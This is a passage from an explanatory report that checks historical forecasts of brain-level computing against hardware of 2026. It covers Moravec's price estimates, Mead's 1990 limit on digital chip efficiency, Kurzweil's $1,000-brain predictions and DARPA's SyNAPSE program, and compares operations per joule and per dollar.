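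Another reader, Paul Hughes, thought that structures inside each neuron might compute too, which would raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec answered that he had started from what the retina as a whole accomplishes. The main advantage of this method is that the estimate already includes every mechanism that contributes, known or unknown. It would be too low only if the retina does something useful that nobody had noticed.

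Dan Clemmensen, an engineer, objected to the assumption that the cheap machine would be a general-purpose computer. He suggested adding reprogrammable chips to a desktop machine, much as chess chips had been added to an ordinary computer to build Deep Blue. Moravec granted that special hardware sometimes helps but thought the advantage might be brief, because ordinary processors tend to catch up. In AI they have not, which greatly affects how his forecast turned out.

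### Did the price forecast come true?

Moravec's dates came from a chart of 150 computers built between 1900 and 1997, showing how many MIPS $1,000 would buy. He chose that price because a machine that does a person's work makes economic sense only if it costs less than a person. He calculated that personal computers of 1999 were a million times too slow. Closing the gap would take 20 doublings, which meant 20 years at the pace of the late 1990s or 30 years at the pace of the 1980s.

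Ordinary processors have fallen far behind that schedule. A good desktop processor in 2026 might have 16 cores running at 5 billion cycles a second. At two instructions per cycle, the guess used above for LineShine's processor, it would execute about 160,000 MIPS. That is still about 600 times too slow, and since 1999 desktop processors' speed has doubled only about every 2.5 years.

Graphics chips have kept up with Moravec's forecast. NVIDIA launched the RTX 5080, a graphics card for home computers, for $999 in 2025 and rates it at about 1.1×10^14 16-bit FLOP per second. The rest of the computer costs extra, but the dollar has lost about half its value since 1998, so the whole machine costs close to Moravec's $1,000 in 1998 dollars.

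Whether the forecast came true depends on whether ordinary processors or graphics cards count. Moravec told Sandberg that his MIPS figures came from benchmark suites representative of most programs, which supports using ordinary processors. But he credited Deep Blue with 3 million MIPS for chess, although its general-purpose processors managed only about a thousand. By the same rule, a graphics card that processes images or runs a neural network should be rated as highly as the much larger ordinary computer it replaces. This seems the better approach, because the retina benchmark itself came from image processing. The price forecast came true on time if graphics cards are rated this way, but it will almost certainly fail in 2030 if only ordinary processors count.

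Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese article about a new interview with Moravec, reports that he considers AI to be broadly on the course he predicted. He admitted that he had expected people to program advanced AI in separate modules and had not foreseen neural networks that learn their abilities from data.

His forecasts for large machines also did well. In *Mind Children*, he predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would perform 10^13 operations per second before 2010. Moravec noted that Virginia Tech passed that speed in 2004 with 1,100 Macintosh computers that cost about $6 million. In the 1998 paper, he predicted that supercomputers would pass 10^14 operations per second within a decade, and in 2008 the American supercomputer Roadrunner reached 10^15 FLOP per second.

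### Have computers matched his benchmark on 20 watts?

Roadrunner drew about 2.3 megawatts, enough to power more than 100,000 brains. Moravec's forecast did not rule that out. In the 1998 paper he mentioned energy only in passing, for example when he noted that smaller components use less of it and that heat was a growing problem for chip designers. He gave no figure for the brain's power or for operations per watt. The dates in *Mind Children* were likewise based on how much computing power a given sum of money would buy.

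His benchmark implies an efficiency of 10^14 / 20 = 5×10^12 instructions per joule. The table compares this with the most efficient hardware of 2026.

| Type of computing | Operations per joule | Compared with 5×10^12 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit AI chip, peak | 9×10^12 | 1.8 times higher |
| 8-bit AI chip, peak | 4.5×10^12 | 10% lower |
| 16-bit AI chip, peak | 2.25×10^12 | 2.2 times too low |
| AI system, sustained | about 10^12 | 5 times too low |
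| 64-bit supercomputer | 7.3×10^10 | about 70 times too low |
| Ordinary processor instruction | about 10^9 | about 5,000 times too low |

An NVIDIA B200 is therefore more efficient than Moravec's estimate for the brain at 4 bits but less efficient at 16. The 8-bit row probably fits his reasoning best, since digital images usually store each brightness value in 8 bits and he allowed one byte (8 bits) of memory per synapse. At 8 bits, the chip falls just short of his estimate even at peak performance. In sustained use, AI systems are still about five times less efficient than his estimate. If their efficiency doubles every 2.6 years, they will match it in about 2032.

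Home computers are further from the brain's efficiency. The RTX 5080 draws up to 360 watts, so at 16 bits it does about 3×10^11 operations per joule, a sixteenth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. A computer with this card fulfils his price forecast and roughly matches his estimate of the brain's speed, but it uses at least 18 times as much power as the brain.

His 1988 benchmark would have been easier to meet. It put the brain at 10^13 operations per second, which on 20 watts is 5×10^11 operations per joule. NVIDIA's A100 passed that in 2020 with 16-bit arithmetic, and Sharma's figure for sustained AI work in 2026 is twice the benchmark. At recent rates of improvement, Moravec's switch from counting neurons to measuring volume adds six to nine years to the time computers need to match the brain's efficiency.

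## Carver Mead's 1990 forecast that digital chips would stall

Moravec based his dates on the price of computing, but Carver Mead, a chip designer at the California Institute of Technology, looked at energy use and was much more pessimistic about digital computers. In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), Mead predicted that digital chips would become about 100 times more efficient and then reach physical limits, still ten million times less efficient than the brain. He gave no date for matching the brain because he did not expect digital technology to do it.

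### The calculation

A typical microprocessor of 1990 did about 10 million operations a second on about 1 watt, or 10^-7 joules per operation. A whole computer, including its circuit boards, fans and power supply, used about 10^-5 joules per operation, a hundred times as much.

The smallest transistors of the time measured about a micrometre. Mead expected engineers to make them ten times smaller within ten years, and thought that transistors much smaller than that would stop working. Shrinking a transistor tenfold in length and width fits 100 times as many into the same area, and he assumed that efficiency would improve by about the same factor. The best possible digital chip would therefore use about one nanojoule per operation, and a complete computer would use 100 to 1,000 times more. He allowed that somebody might invent a new kind of device without these limits, but he knew of no candidate,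 even among superconducting devices.

Mead assumed that the brain has 10^15 synapses, each receiving about ten pulses a second, which makes 10^16 operations a second. He put the brain's power at "a few watts" and rounded the energy per operation to 10^-16 joules.

| System | Joules per operation | Multiple of the brain's energy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole computer, 1990 | 10^-5 | 100 billion |
| Digital chip, 1990 | 10^-7 | 1 billion |
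| Best possible digital chip | 10^-9 | 10 million |
| Brain | 10^-16 | 1 |

Mead concluded that even a digital system at the limit would need 10 megawatts (10^16 operations a second at 10^-9 joules each) to process information as fast as one brain.

Mead's 10-megawatt figure depends only on his count of the brain's operations, which is ten times the top of Carlsmith's range for pulses arriving at synapses. The factor of ten million also depends on the brain's power. If the brain uses 20 watts, each of Mead's operations uses 2×10^-15 joules, and the factor falls to 500,000.

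### Where the energy went

Mead thought computers used more energy than the brain because of how engineers used transistors, not because the brain had better components. In 1990, switching one of the smallest transistors, by charging the gate that controls its current, took about 10^-13 joules, but a digital operation used a million times as much. He expected the switching energy to fall to about 10^-15 joules within ten years, only ten times his figure for an operation in the brain.

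Mead attributed a factor of 100 to wires, because a circuit that charges a gate must also charge the wire leading to it, which holds far more charge than the gate. He attributed the remaining factor of 10,000 to digital logic. Digital designers use transistors as on-off switches, combine them into circuits that compute AND, OR and NOT, and then build multiplication out of those circuits. A typical operation switched about 10,000 transistors.

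Designers could reduce the energy lost in wires by keeping data close to where the chip uses it. This works for digital chips too, and Mead's group had already built some that used 10 to 100 times less power.

Mead proposed recovering the factor of 10,000 by using the physics of the transistor directly. Over a wide range, the current through a transistor grows exponentially with the voltage on its gate, much as the current through a nerve membrane grows with the voltage across it. Currents that flow into one wire add up, so the chip needs no adding circuit, and the charge that collects on the wire is their sum over time. A few transistors can then do a job that takes thousands in a digital circuit. He called systems built on these principles neuromorphic.

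Mead's main example was a silicon retina designed by Misha Mahowald, who worked with him at Caltech. A grid of resistors links each light sensor to its six neighbours, and the voltage at each point in the grid settles at a weighted average of the light nearby. Each pixel outputs the difference between its own light and that average, which makes edges stand out.

One such retina chip used 10^-4 watts to do a job that would take a digital computer about 10^7 operations a second, which works out to 10^-11 joules per operation. By Mead's figures, it was 10,000 times as efficient as a digital chip made with the same technology, but the brain was still 100,000 times as efficient as the retina chip. The chip achieved this efficiency only on the one task it was wired to perform.

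Mead also forecast that within one or two decades a whole silicon wafer would work as a single analog system and do about 10^13 operations a second. He thought digital circuits were badly suited to this because one faulty transistor can ruin a digital chip and a wafer full of digital chips would give off more than 100 watts of heat.

### AI chips went far past the limit

The forecast for digital chips was fairly accurate for ten years. A hundredfold gain in a decade is close to the 76-fold gain Koomey's law gives. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* puts the energy per operation in the nanojoule range for systems such as the Pentium III, which Intel launched in 1999.

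But progress continued after that, if more slowly. Hans Hilgenkamp, a professor at the University of Twente, told IO+ (2025), a Dutch technology news site, that switching one transistor takes 10^-17 joules, a hundredth of what Mead expected for 2000. Mead also underestimated how tightly engineers could pack transistors. He expected density to increase by a factor of about 100. A modern graphics chip has about 200 billion transistors, according to the 2024 article *Neuromorphic engineering*, while Intel's 486, a leading processor of 1990, had 1.2 million. Even if the modern chip has ten times the area, its transistors are more than 10,000 times as dense.

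AI chips gained even more by using operations that need less energy. At its 16-bit rating, an NVIDIA B200 uses about 0.9 picojoules to multiply two numbers and add the result to a total, roughly a thousandth of Mead's limit. Sharma estimates a similar 1 picojoule per operation for AI systems in sustained use. That figure includes cooling and other equipment, which Mead had expected to raise the energy per operation to at least 100 times his limit for the chip. Shorter numbers account for only part of the improvement, since the supercomputer KAIROS uses 14 picojoules per 64-bit operation, about a seventieth of the limit.

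A DGX B200 server, with eight B200 chips, has a peak speed of 1.8×10^16 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, more than Mead's estimate for the brain. It draws at most about 14 kilowatts, while Mead expected a digital computer matching the brain to need 10 megawatts.

The server still uses far more power than a brain. Mead estimated that the brain performs 10^16 operations per joule, which is about 4,400 times as many as the B200 performs at 16 bits and 1,100 times as many as it performs at 4 bits. He was right that digital chips would stay well behind his estimate for the brain, but the gap is much smaller than the factor of ten million he expected to last.

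The forecast was too pessimistic even by the reasoning in Mead's own paper. He derived his limit by shrinking the transistors and wires used in a 1990 digital operation. He left out the 10- to 100-fold reduction in energy use that his group had already achieved in digital chips by keeping data local, which would have lowered the limit to between 10^-11 and 10^-10 joules. He also assumed that each operation would keep switching about as many transistors.

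More recent estimates of the limit for digital chips deserve similar caution. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* gives a typical estimate of about 100 femtojoules per operation for conventional digital chips, but the B200's 4-bit rating already works out at about 110 femtojoules. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit is 500 times lower than the paper's.

### Ordinary instructions stayed close to it

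Mead's figure of 10 million operations a second describes a microprocessor running ordinary instructions. For these, the forecast was much more accurate.

Özyılmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of ARM and x86-64 Laptop-Class Processors*, tested a laptop with Apple's 2023 M3 processor and one with a 2019 AMD Ryzen processor. One test multiplied two 256-by-256 tables of whole numbers, which takes about 34 million multiplications and additions. The M3 used 0.84 nanojoules per operation, slightly less than Mead's limit, and the Ryzen used 5.36.

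Each multiplication or addition takes several instructions, because the processor must also load numbers and keep track of its place in the tables. Özyılmaz separately recorded how many instructions per second the processors executed. Dividing each processor's power by its rate gives about 0.1 nanojoules per instruction for the M3 and 0.6 to 0.7 for the Ryzen. These figures are rough because the instruction counts come from different versions of the programs and the M3's power figure excludes its idle power.

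By this estimate, ordinary instructions have become 150 to 900 times more efficient since 1990, compared with the 100-fold gain Mead expected. If Koomey's law had continued at its original pace until 2023, the gain would have been about 1.6 million-fold. For this kind of computing, Mead's forecast of a stall was much more accurate than an extrapolation of the trend.

Mead was less accurate about complete computers, which he expected to use at least 10^-7 joules per operation. The Chinese supercomputer LineShine is estimated to use about 10^-9 joules per ordinary instruction, a hundredth as much.

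Processors can also execute an instruction with much less than a nanojoule, which was Mead's limit. *Reducing Instruction-Fetch Energy in RISC-V for Embedded AI Processing* (2026) describes a small embedded processor that ran an image-recognition network in about 7.2 million instructions, using 117 microjoules. That is 16 picojoules per instruction, about a sixtieth of Mead's limit. The run took 0.13 seconds, so the processor was about five times as fast as Mead's 1990 microprocessor and used less than a thousandth of the power. *Optimizing Energy Efficiency in Subthreshold RISC-V Cores* (2025) describes a small processor that runs at very low voltage and averages 7 picojoules per instruction.

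These simple processors use roughly a million times as much energy per instruction as the 10^-17 joules that Hilgenkamp gave for switching a transistor, which is the ratio Mead found in 1990. The match is approximate, because small processors often use older and larger transistors. It suggests that the energy per instruction on a simple processor fell about as fast as the energy needed to switch a transistor, while designers of fast processors used much of the gain to increase speed.

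A fast processor uses a lot of energy working out which instructions it can run early or at the same time. Dally (2023), in *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware*, put the energy used per instruction on one such processor, the ARM A-15, at 250 picojoules. Adding two 16-bit numbers takes 0.032 picojoules, so about 99.99% of the energy used by an instruction that adds them is overhead. Even a small embedded processor used 40% of its energy on its instruction memory and only 18% on its arithmetic unit.

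AI and graphics chips spread this overhead over many calculations at once. *Apple vs. Oranges* (2025) measured the efficiency of matrix multiplication on Apple's M1 to M4 chips, each of which combines ordinary processor cores with a graphics processor. Plain code on the ordinary cores managed less than 1 gigaFLOPS per watt, so each operation used more than Mead's nanojoule. Apple's own software for the graphics processor reached between 210 and 460 gigaFLOPS per watt, or 2 to 5 picojoules per operation. Two other programs for the same graphics processors were about ten times less efficient, so a large part of the gain depends on well-written software.

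### Did Mead predict correctly?

According to *Our Technology*, an undated page from Kwabena Boahen's Stanford laboratory, Mead "predicted correctly" that the brain would still be ten million times as efficient as today's computers. The page compares the energy a computer uses per instruction with the energy the brain uses each time a pulse activates a synapse. Boahen joined Mead's lab in 1990, according to Scientific American's *Neuroelectronics Make Smarter Computer Chips*, and went on to build neuromorphic chips.

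According to the Stanford page, a computer executing one instruction for every synaptic activation would consume 100 megawatts, ten times Mead's figure. At the efficiency of the two laptop processors, 10^16 instructions a second would take about 1 megawatt on the M3 and 6 or 7 on the Ryzen. Mead's 10 megawatts is therefore still within a factor of ten of what ordinary processors would need, but Stanford's 100 is now much too high.

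The Stanford conclusion and the thousandfold error for AI chips are compatible because they concern different operations. An ordinary instruction still uses roughly as much energy as Mead predicted, but a multiplication on an AI chip uses about a thousandth of that.

The AI chip seems the fairer test, because Mead wrote about the best digital technology anyone could imagine, not just general-purpose processors. The effect of a pulse at a synapse is also more like a multiplication and addition than an arbitrary instruction, and engineers who need 10^16 such operations a second would not use ordinary processors. Mead's forecast failed for digital chips in general, but it was a good forecast for general-purpose processors.

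### What Mead said in 2022

As late as 2018, Mead told the trade magazine DCD that neuromorphic chips would certainly become far more efficient, faster and cheaper than the big computers of the time. He was in no hurry, though, and recalled that neural networks had been out of fashion for 30 years before they succeeded.

In *Neuromorphic Engineering*, Mead (2022) raised his estimate of the energy wasted by moving data around a digital chip from a factor of 100 to a factor of more than 1,000. He added that sending a signal off the chip takes at least another thousand times as much energy. According to Dally's figures, moving one bit a millimetre across a chip takes about 100 femtojoules, a hundred times the energy needed to add one bit.

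To estimate the energy used by logic, he replaced the figure of 10,000 transistors per operation with one from Intel's neuromorphic research community, which says that modern processors devote about a million transistors per core to floating-point arithmetic. The two figures are not comparable, because the million transistors process several numbers at once and do not all switch for every operation. The larger figure therefore does not mean that logic became 100 times less efficient.

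He also raised his estimate of how much energy digital designers could save by keeping data local, from a factor of 10–100 to as much as 1,000. Much of the paper describes how they achieved these savings. The games market paid for the development of graphics processors, and in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky used two of them to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the current boom in neural networks. Google then calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would need twice as many data centres. It designed a chip for running neural networks, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and claimed that it performed 30 to 80 times as many operations per joule as processors and graphics chips of the same generation.

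The TPU saves energy by passing each number directly from one multiplier to the next instead of fetching it again from memory. Mead called it "a beautiful example of minimizing data movement". He had said in 1990 that both digital and analog chips could save energy by moving data less.

Mead also described a digital wafer of the kind he had thought impractical. The American company Cerebras sells a processor 215 millimetres on a side that draws 20 kilowatts, 200 times the heat that had seemed an obstacle in 1990. Water cools it, and the design works around faulty spots on the wafer.

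In one of the paper's examples, Mead used published figures for 4-bit arithmetic to estimate that a digital chip would need 1.5 watts to run a network with 10^12 connections 30 times a second. That is 5×10^-14 joules per connection, a twenty-thousandth of the 1990 limit. The estimate assumes that all the connection strengths fit on the chip. With separate memory chips, he expected storage to take 10 to 100 times more power.

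He still thought an analog version could use 10,000 times less power than the digital chip. It would use 5×10^-18 joules per connection, making it 20 times more efficient than his 1990 figure for the brain. He listed serious obstacles, including noise that builds up from layer to layer, differences between individual transistors, and factories optimised for digital circuits. He also noted that researchers had tried the approach only on a small scale.

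Analog chips built so far have a much smaller advantage. IBM's research chip HERMES stores connection strengths as electrical resistances and multiplies by passing current through them. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* reports that it does up to 9.76×10^12 operations per joule. That is about three and a half times the 8-bit rating of NVIDIA's H100 without sparsity, and roughly equal to the B200's 4-bit rating.

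## Kurzweil's forecasts of brain-level computing

The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil expected progress in digital chips to speed up, not stall as Mead expected. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the speed of the human brain by 2019. A graphics card at that price in 2019 was roughly 50 to 400 times too slow, by his own estimate of the brain's speed. Kurzweil also argued that energy would not limit computers, but he set no date for matching the brain's efficiency.

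### Counting connections

From 1992 to 2001 Kurzweil used a single estimate of the brain's speed. He assumed 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second at each connection:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2×10^16 calculations per second.

Kurzweil's estimate is high mainly because it assumes 200 calculations a second for each connection. He later derived that number from the five milliseconds a connection needs to reset, which makes it a maximum rate. Carlsmith's range for the average neuron is 0.1 to 1 pulses a second. With Kurzweil's 10^14 connections, that gives 10^13 to 10^14 pulses a second, at least 200 times below Kurzweil's figure of 2×10^16 calculations a second. A program that updates every connection 200 times a second would need that many calculations, but a more efficient one could skip the connections that are silent.

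Kurzweil's first date for reaching this number was 2012. *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* (Kurzweil, 1992) started from the Ricoh RN100, a computer built to run neural networks, which handled 128 million connections a second and was about 150 million times too slow. Kurzweil assumed that engineers would double both the number of circuits and the speed of each one every 18 months. Neural computers would then become a thousand times faster every seven and a half years, and a personal one would match the brain in about 20 years. But circuits stopped getting much faster in the mid-2000s because chips were overheating. A good home graphics card of 2012 did about 3×10^12 FLOP per second, which was more than 6,000 times too slow.

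The 1999 book moved the date to 2019. Two years later Kurzweil published a summary of his next book, and Molloy (2001) copied it to a mailing list in *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page*. The summary includes the formula behind his dates. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years in the early twentieth century, every two years in the 1950s and 1960s, and every year by the 1990s, so he assumed the doubling time would keep shrinking. The formula gives 2.5×10^9 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2000 and reaches 2×10^16 in late 2023, although the summary's text says "around 2020".

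Kurzweil also assumed that computers after 2000 would mostly do neural-network calculations, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. He guessed the direction of hardware well, so a graphics card is the right machine to test his forecast on.

### The estimates of 2005 and 2024

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil separated two tasks. The first was to reproduce what the brain can do, without copying its individual neurons. For this he scaled up from programs that did the work of small parts of the brain:

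- Moravec's retina estimate gave about 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain.
- Lloyd Watts, who built software models of human hearing, estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10^11 calculations per second. Kurzweil put the brain regions responsible at 0.1% or more of the brain's neurons, which again gave about 10^14.
- A University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum needed 10^8 calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron. For 10^11 neurons, that makes 10^15.

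Kurzweil took the agreement between these results as support for the method. To be cautious, he adopted 10^16, ten times the highest of the three. The hearing estimate is an upper bound, since a share larger than 0.1% would lower it.

The second task was "uploading", or copying a particular person's memories and personality. Kurzweil thought this might require simulating each connection in detail. He rounded the earlier estimate to 10^16 connection events per second and allowed 1,000 calculations for each, which gave 10^19 calculations per second.

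By 2024 he had lowered the first estimate. According to *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a reader's review of *The Singularity Is Nearer*, the book puts the brain at 10^14 calculations per second, the same as Moravec's figure.

| Year | Calculations per second | Basis | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 2×10^16 | Connections × rate | 2012, in a personal neural computer |
| 1999 | 2×10^16 | Connections × rate | 2019, for $1,000 |
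| 2001 | 2×10^16 | Connections × rate | 2020 or 2023, for $1,000 |
| 2005 | 10^16 | Models of brain regions, rounded up | 2025 or about 2020, for $1,000 |
| 2005 | 10^19 | Detailed simulation of connections | About 2040, for uploading |
| 2024 | 10^14 | Functional equivalence | Already reached, by his own price data |

The 2005 book has two dates because Kurzweil read 2025 off his price chart and then looked for ways to get there sooner. He wrote that specialised chips could be a thousand times cheaper for repetitive work. He also wrote that a computer could borrow idle capacity from others on the internet, which he thought would add another factor of 100 to 1,000. The borrowed capacity should not count towards a forecast about price, since somebody else has paid for those computers.

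### Did $1,000 buy a brain's worth of computing?

NVIDIA's RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card for home computers, was on sale throughout 2019 at an official starting price of $999. Kurzweil's $1,000 was in 1999 dollars, worth about $1,500 in 2019, which leaves about $500 for the rest of the computer. The table compares the card with the RTX 5080 of 2025, using NVIDIA's peak ratings without sparsity.

| | RTX 2080 Ti | RTX 5080 |
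|---|---|---|
| Launch price | $999 | $999 |
| Rated power | 250 W | 360 W |
| 16-bit operations per second | 5.4×10^13 | 1.1×10^14 |
| 4-bit operations per second | 4.3×10^14 | 9×10^14 |
| Shortfall from 2×10^16, at 16 bits | about 370 times | about 180 times |
| Shortfall from 2×10^16, at 4 bits | about 46 times | about 22 times |

The 2019 forecast failed at every precision, and a card released six years after the deadline still falls well short. Kurzweil was counting neural connections, each of which takes two of the operations NVIDIA counts, so on that reading every shortfall in the table would double. But one passage in the 1999 book gives the price as $4,000, which would cut the shortfalls to a quarter.

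The 2005 forecast came somewhat closer because its benchmark was half as high. In 2025, the date on Kurzweil's chart, the RTX 5080 was about 90 times too slow to meet it at 16-bit precision and 11 times too slow at 4-bit precision.

Memory fell short of Kurzweil's forecast too. He estimated that the brain's working knowledge takes up 10^13 bits, or 1.25 terabytes, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computer memory by about 2018, but it bought roughly a tenth of that. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, about 1% of his figure, so if it ran a program that needed 1.25 terabytes, it would be idle most of the time while data loaded.

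Both misses occurred because computing power per dollar grew more slowly than Kurzweil's formula requires. It had to double about once a year, on average, between 2000 and 2025. From the formula's starting point in 2000 to the RTX 5080 at 16-bit precision, it doubled about every 1.6 years. Over 25 years, the difference comes to a factor of more than 400.

Kurzweil's supercomputer forecasts were closer. In 2001 he expected a supercomputer to reach 2×10^16 calculations per second by 2010, which happened in 2013. In 2005 he expected one to reach 10^16 calculations per second early in the 2010s, and Japan's K computer passed that speed in 2011. It drew about 12.7 megawatts, roughly as much power as 600,000 human brains.

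### Why Kurzweil thought energy would not be a limit

Unlike Moravec, Kurzweil discussed energy at some length. The 2005 book has a chart of the watts a computer needs per MIPS, which had been falling exponentially for decades. He acknowledged that total speed was also rising exponentially, so computers could still run hotter. He proposed using many slow processors instead of a few fast ones, because a slower processor can run at a lower voltage and so needs much less power. He pointed out that the brain works this way, with 100 trillion slow connections that each use very little power, and that Intel had begun putting several processors on one chip.

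Chip designers took the approach Kurzweil described, and modern AI chips do thousands of calculations at once. But by the time he wrote, designers could no longer lower voltages much further. He thought energy efficiency could improve as fast as price. Between the RTX 2080 Ti and the RTX 5080, 16-bit speed per dollar roughly doubled, while operations per joule rose only about 45%.

Kurzweil did not think parallel processing would be enough in the long run, so he relied on reversible computing, which computes without erasing information. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit releases at least about 3×10^-21 joules of heat at room temperature. Ordinary logic erases bits constantly. An AND gate, for example, takes two bits and outputs one, and the inputs cannot be recovered from an output of 0. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM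 showed that a computer can do any calculation reversibly by keeping its intermediate results, copying out the answer and then running the calculation backwards to clear its memory.

In principle, a reversible computer needs energy only to output answers and correct errors. Kurzweil thought both would take little energy. He reasoned that if one operation in 10^10 went wrong, energy use would still fall by a factor of 10^10. *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, which summarises his replies to critics, includes his claim that reversible computing could reduce energy use and heat by many orders of magnitude.

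Engineers try to build reversible chips from ordinary transistors. They raise and lower voltages gradually and return the electric charge to the power supply, whereas a normal chip turns that charge's energy into heat. This makes the circuits slower and larger, and it requires a power supply that wastes very little energy. Michael Frank and other students at MIT built small reversible processors in the 1990s. Frank later joined Vaire Computing, a start-up that reported in 2025 that a test chip had recovered part of the energy used in an adding circuit. Vaire planned to sell a reversible AI processor from 2027. None of the leading AI chips or supercomputers of 2026 uses the technique, so it has not yet contributed to the efficiency Kurzweil expected.

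Landauer's principle also explains little of the energy that computers waste today. At 4-bit precision, an NVIDIA B200 uses about 40 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit on each operation, mostly to charge wires and transistors. Reversible circuits could save some of that energy, but so could better conventional designs.

Kurzweil was still confident about energy in March 2025, when an interviewer at a conference asked him about AI's electricity demand. He replied that the problem would "go away over the next few years". According to the transcript in *Ray Kurzweil: 2022-2025 Updates*, he said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had found ways to use less energy. He added that the brain uses very little and that "we can bring that capability to AI", but he did not say how or when.

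### The efficiency his estimates imply

The table gives the implied efficiency of each of Kurzweil's estimates, at 20 watts, and compares it with the hardware of 2026.

| Brain estimate | Operations per joule | B200 at 4 bits, peak | AI system, sustained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (2024) | 5×10^12 | 1.8 times higher | 5 times too low |
| 10^16 (2005) | 5×10^14 | about 55 times too low | 500 times too low |
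| 2×10^16 (1999) | 10^15 | about 110 times too low | 1,000 times too low |
| 10^19 (uploading) | 5×10^17 | about 55,000 times too low | 500,000 times too low |

A home computer would need 22 RTX 5080 graphics cards, computing at 4-bit precision, to reach the speed Kurzweil specified in 1999. The cards would cost about $22,000 and draw 8 kilowatts, 400 times the power of a brain.

Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit for conventional chips is 4.7×10^15 operations per joule. The table's efficiencies for 10^14, 10^16 and 2×10^16 calculations per second are all below that limit, so ordinary chips might eventually reach them. The uploading estimate of 10^19 calculations per second implies an efficiency about 100 times the limit. If that estimate is correct, copying a person on 20 watts would require reversible computing or some other departure from conventional chips.

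### What counts as a correct prediction?

Kurzweil thinks his forecasts have done well. In 2010 he graded 147 predictions that his 1999 book had made for 2009, and judged 127 correct or essentially correct. In his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he wrote that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity" and that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. When Science Friday asked why he had been right about AI and other experts had not, he credited his graph of computing power per dollar.

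The graph supports his general claim that computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper, despite repeated warnings that Moore's law was ending. But an 11,200-fold gain is much less than he forecast. In 2005 he wrote that personal computers did more than 10^9 calculations per second and would do 10^16 by 2025, which required roughly a millionfold gain by 2023. According to the review that reported his new brain estimate, the slope of the chart in the 2024 book shows that computing power per dollar doubled every 18.4 months over 80 years. That is close to the steady 18 months he assumed in 1992, with little sign of the acceleration he built into the 2001 formula.

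Kurzweil's price data also show that the $1,000 forecasts failed. He told Science Friday that a dollar now buys 135 billion calculations per second, or 1.35×10^14 for $1,000. In Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he said a dollar buys half a trillion, or 5×10^14 for $1,000. The first figure is 150 times too low for his 1999 brain benchmark, and the second is 40 times too low. Both meet the 10^14 estimate in the 2024 book, so lowering the brain estimate makes the failed forecasts look successful. The latest points on his chart are for Google's TPUs, and *Will our children become cyborgs?* points out that customers can rent these but not buy them.

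Independent judges have been harsher. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, had volunteers grade the 1999 book's predictions for 2019, and reported in 2020 that they had judged more than half false. In *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, the reviewer accuses him of picking trends that suit his argument, and suggests that he would make fewer false predictions if he forecast kinds of change and offered the detailed stories only as illustrations. The reviewer still thinks Kurzweil's picture of the future is closer to the truth than most people's.

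Readers of that review argued about which measure to use. One listed processor clock speed, which had stopped rising, among Kurzweil's errors. Another replied that he cared about computing power per dollar, which was still growing. A third complained that when Kurzweil predicted the rise of solar power, he switched from the cost of solar energy to the total installed, which was growing much faster.

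The Singularity is even harder to score. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil dated it to 2045 in his 2005 forecast because he expected the computing power built each year by then to be a billion times greater than all human intelligence. In his 2025 talk, he described it as the time when people would expand their own intelligence a millionfold. The New Republic's *The Prophet* calls the idea "somewhat hard to pin down by design".

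The forecast of a $1,000 machine is much easier to judge because it gives a speed, a price and a year. Kurzweil was right that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper, but he overestimated how fast, and the 2019 date was wrong. The missed date does not settle his better-known prediction of human-level AI by 2029, because AI companies run their models on data-centre hardware that costs far more than $1,000.

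## DARPA's SyNAPSE program and the TrueNorth chip

In 2008 DARPA began paying researchers to build chips modelled on the brain, through a program called SyNAPSE (Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics). The end goal was a machine with 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses that would use one kilowatt and fit into less than two litres. The program led to TrueNorth, a 2014 IBM chip with a million electronic neurons that ran on about 70 milliwatts. Enough TrueNorth chips to provide 10 billion neurons would meet the power goal, but enough to provide 100 trillion synapses would use about 27 times too much power.

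### What the program set out to build

DARPA called for SyNAPSE proposals in April 2008. It wanted the chips mainly for robots and drones that could work without a human operator. In *SyNAPSE*, IBM's project leader, Dharmendra Modha (2008), quoted DARPA's claim that existing computers were "less efficient by a factor of one million to one billion" than biological systems in complex, real-world environments. The claim has no unit, so nobody can check it in operations per joule.

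Two teams won most of the work. DARPA's award notice *Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics (SyNAPSE)* (2008) records a contract of up to $16.2 million with HRL Laboratories, a research company in California. IBM and its university partners won their first contract a month later.

Accounts of the program give different numbers of neurons and synapses, partly because it had goals at three scales.

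| Goal | Neurons | Synapses | Closest IBM result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 1 million | 10 billion | TrueNorth: 1 million neurons, 256 million synapses |
| A system of many chips | 100 million | 1 trillion | 64 TrueNorth chips: 64 million neurons, 16 billion synapses |
| End goal, on 1 kilowatt | 10 billion | 100 trillion | None |

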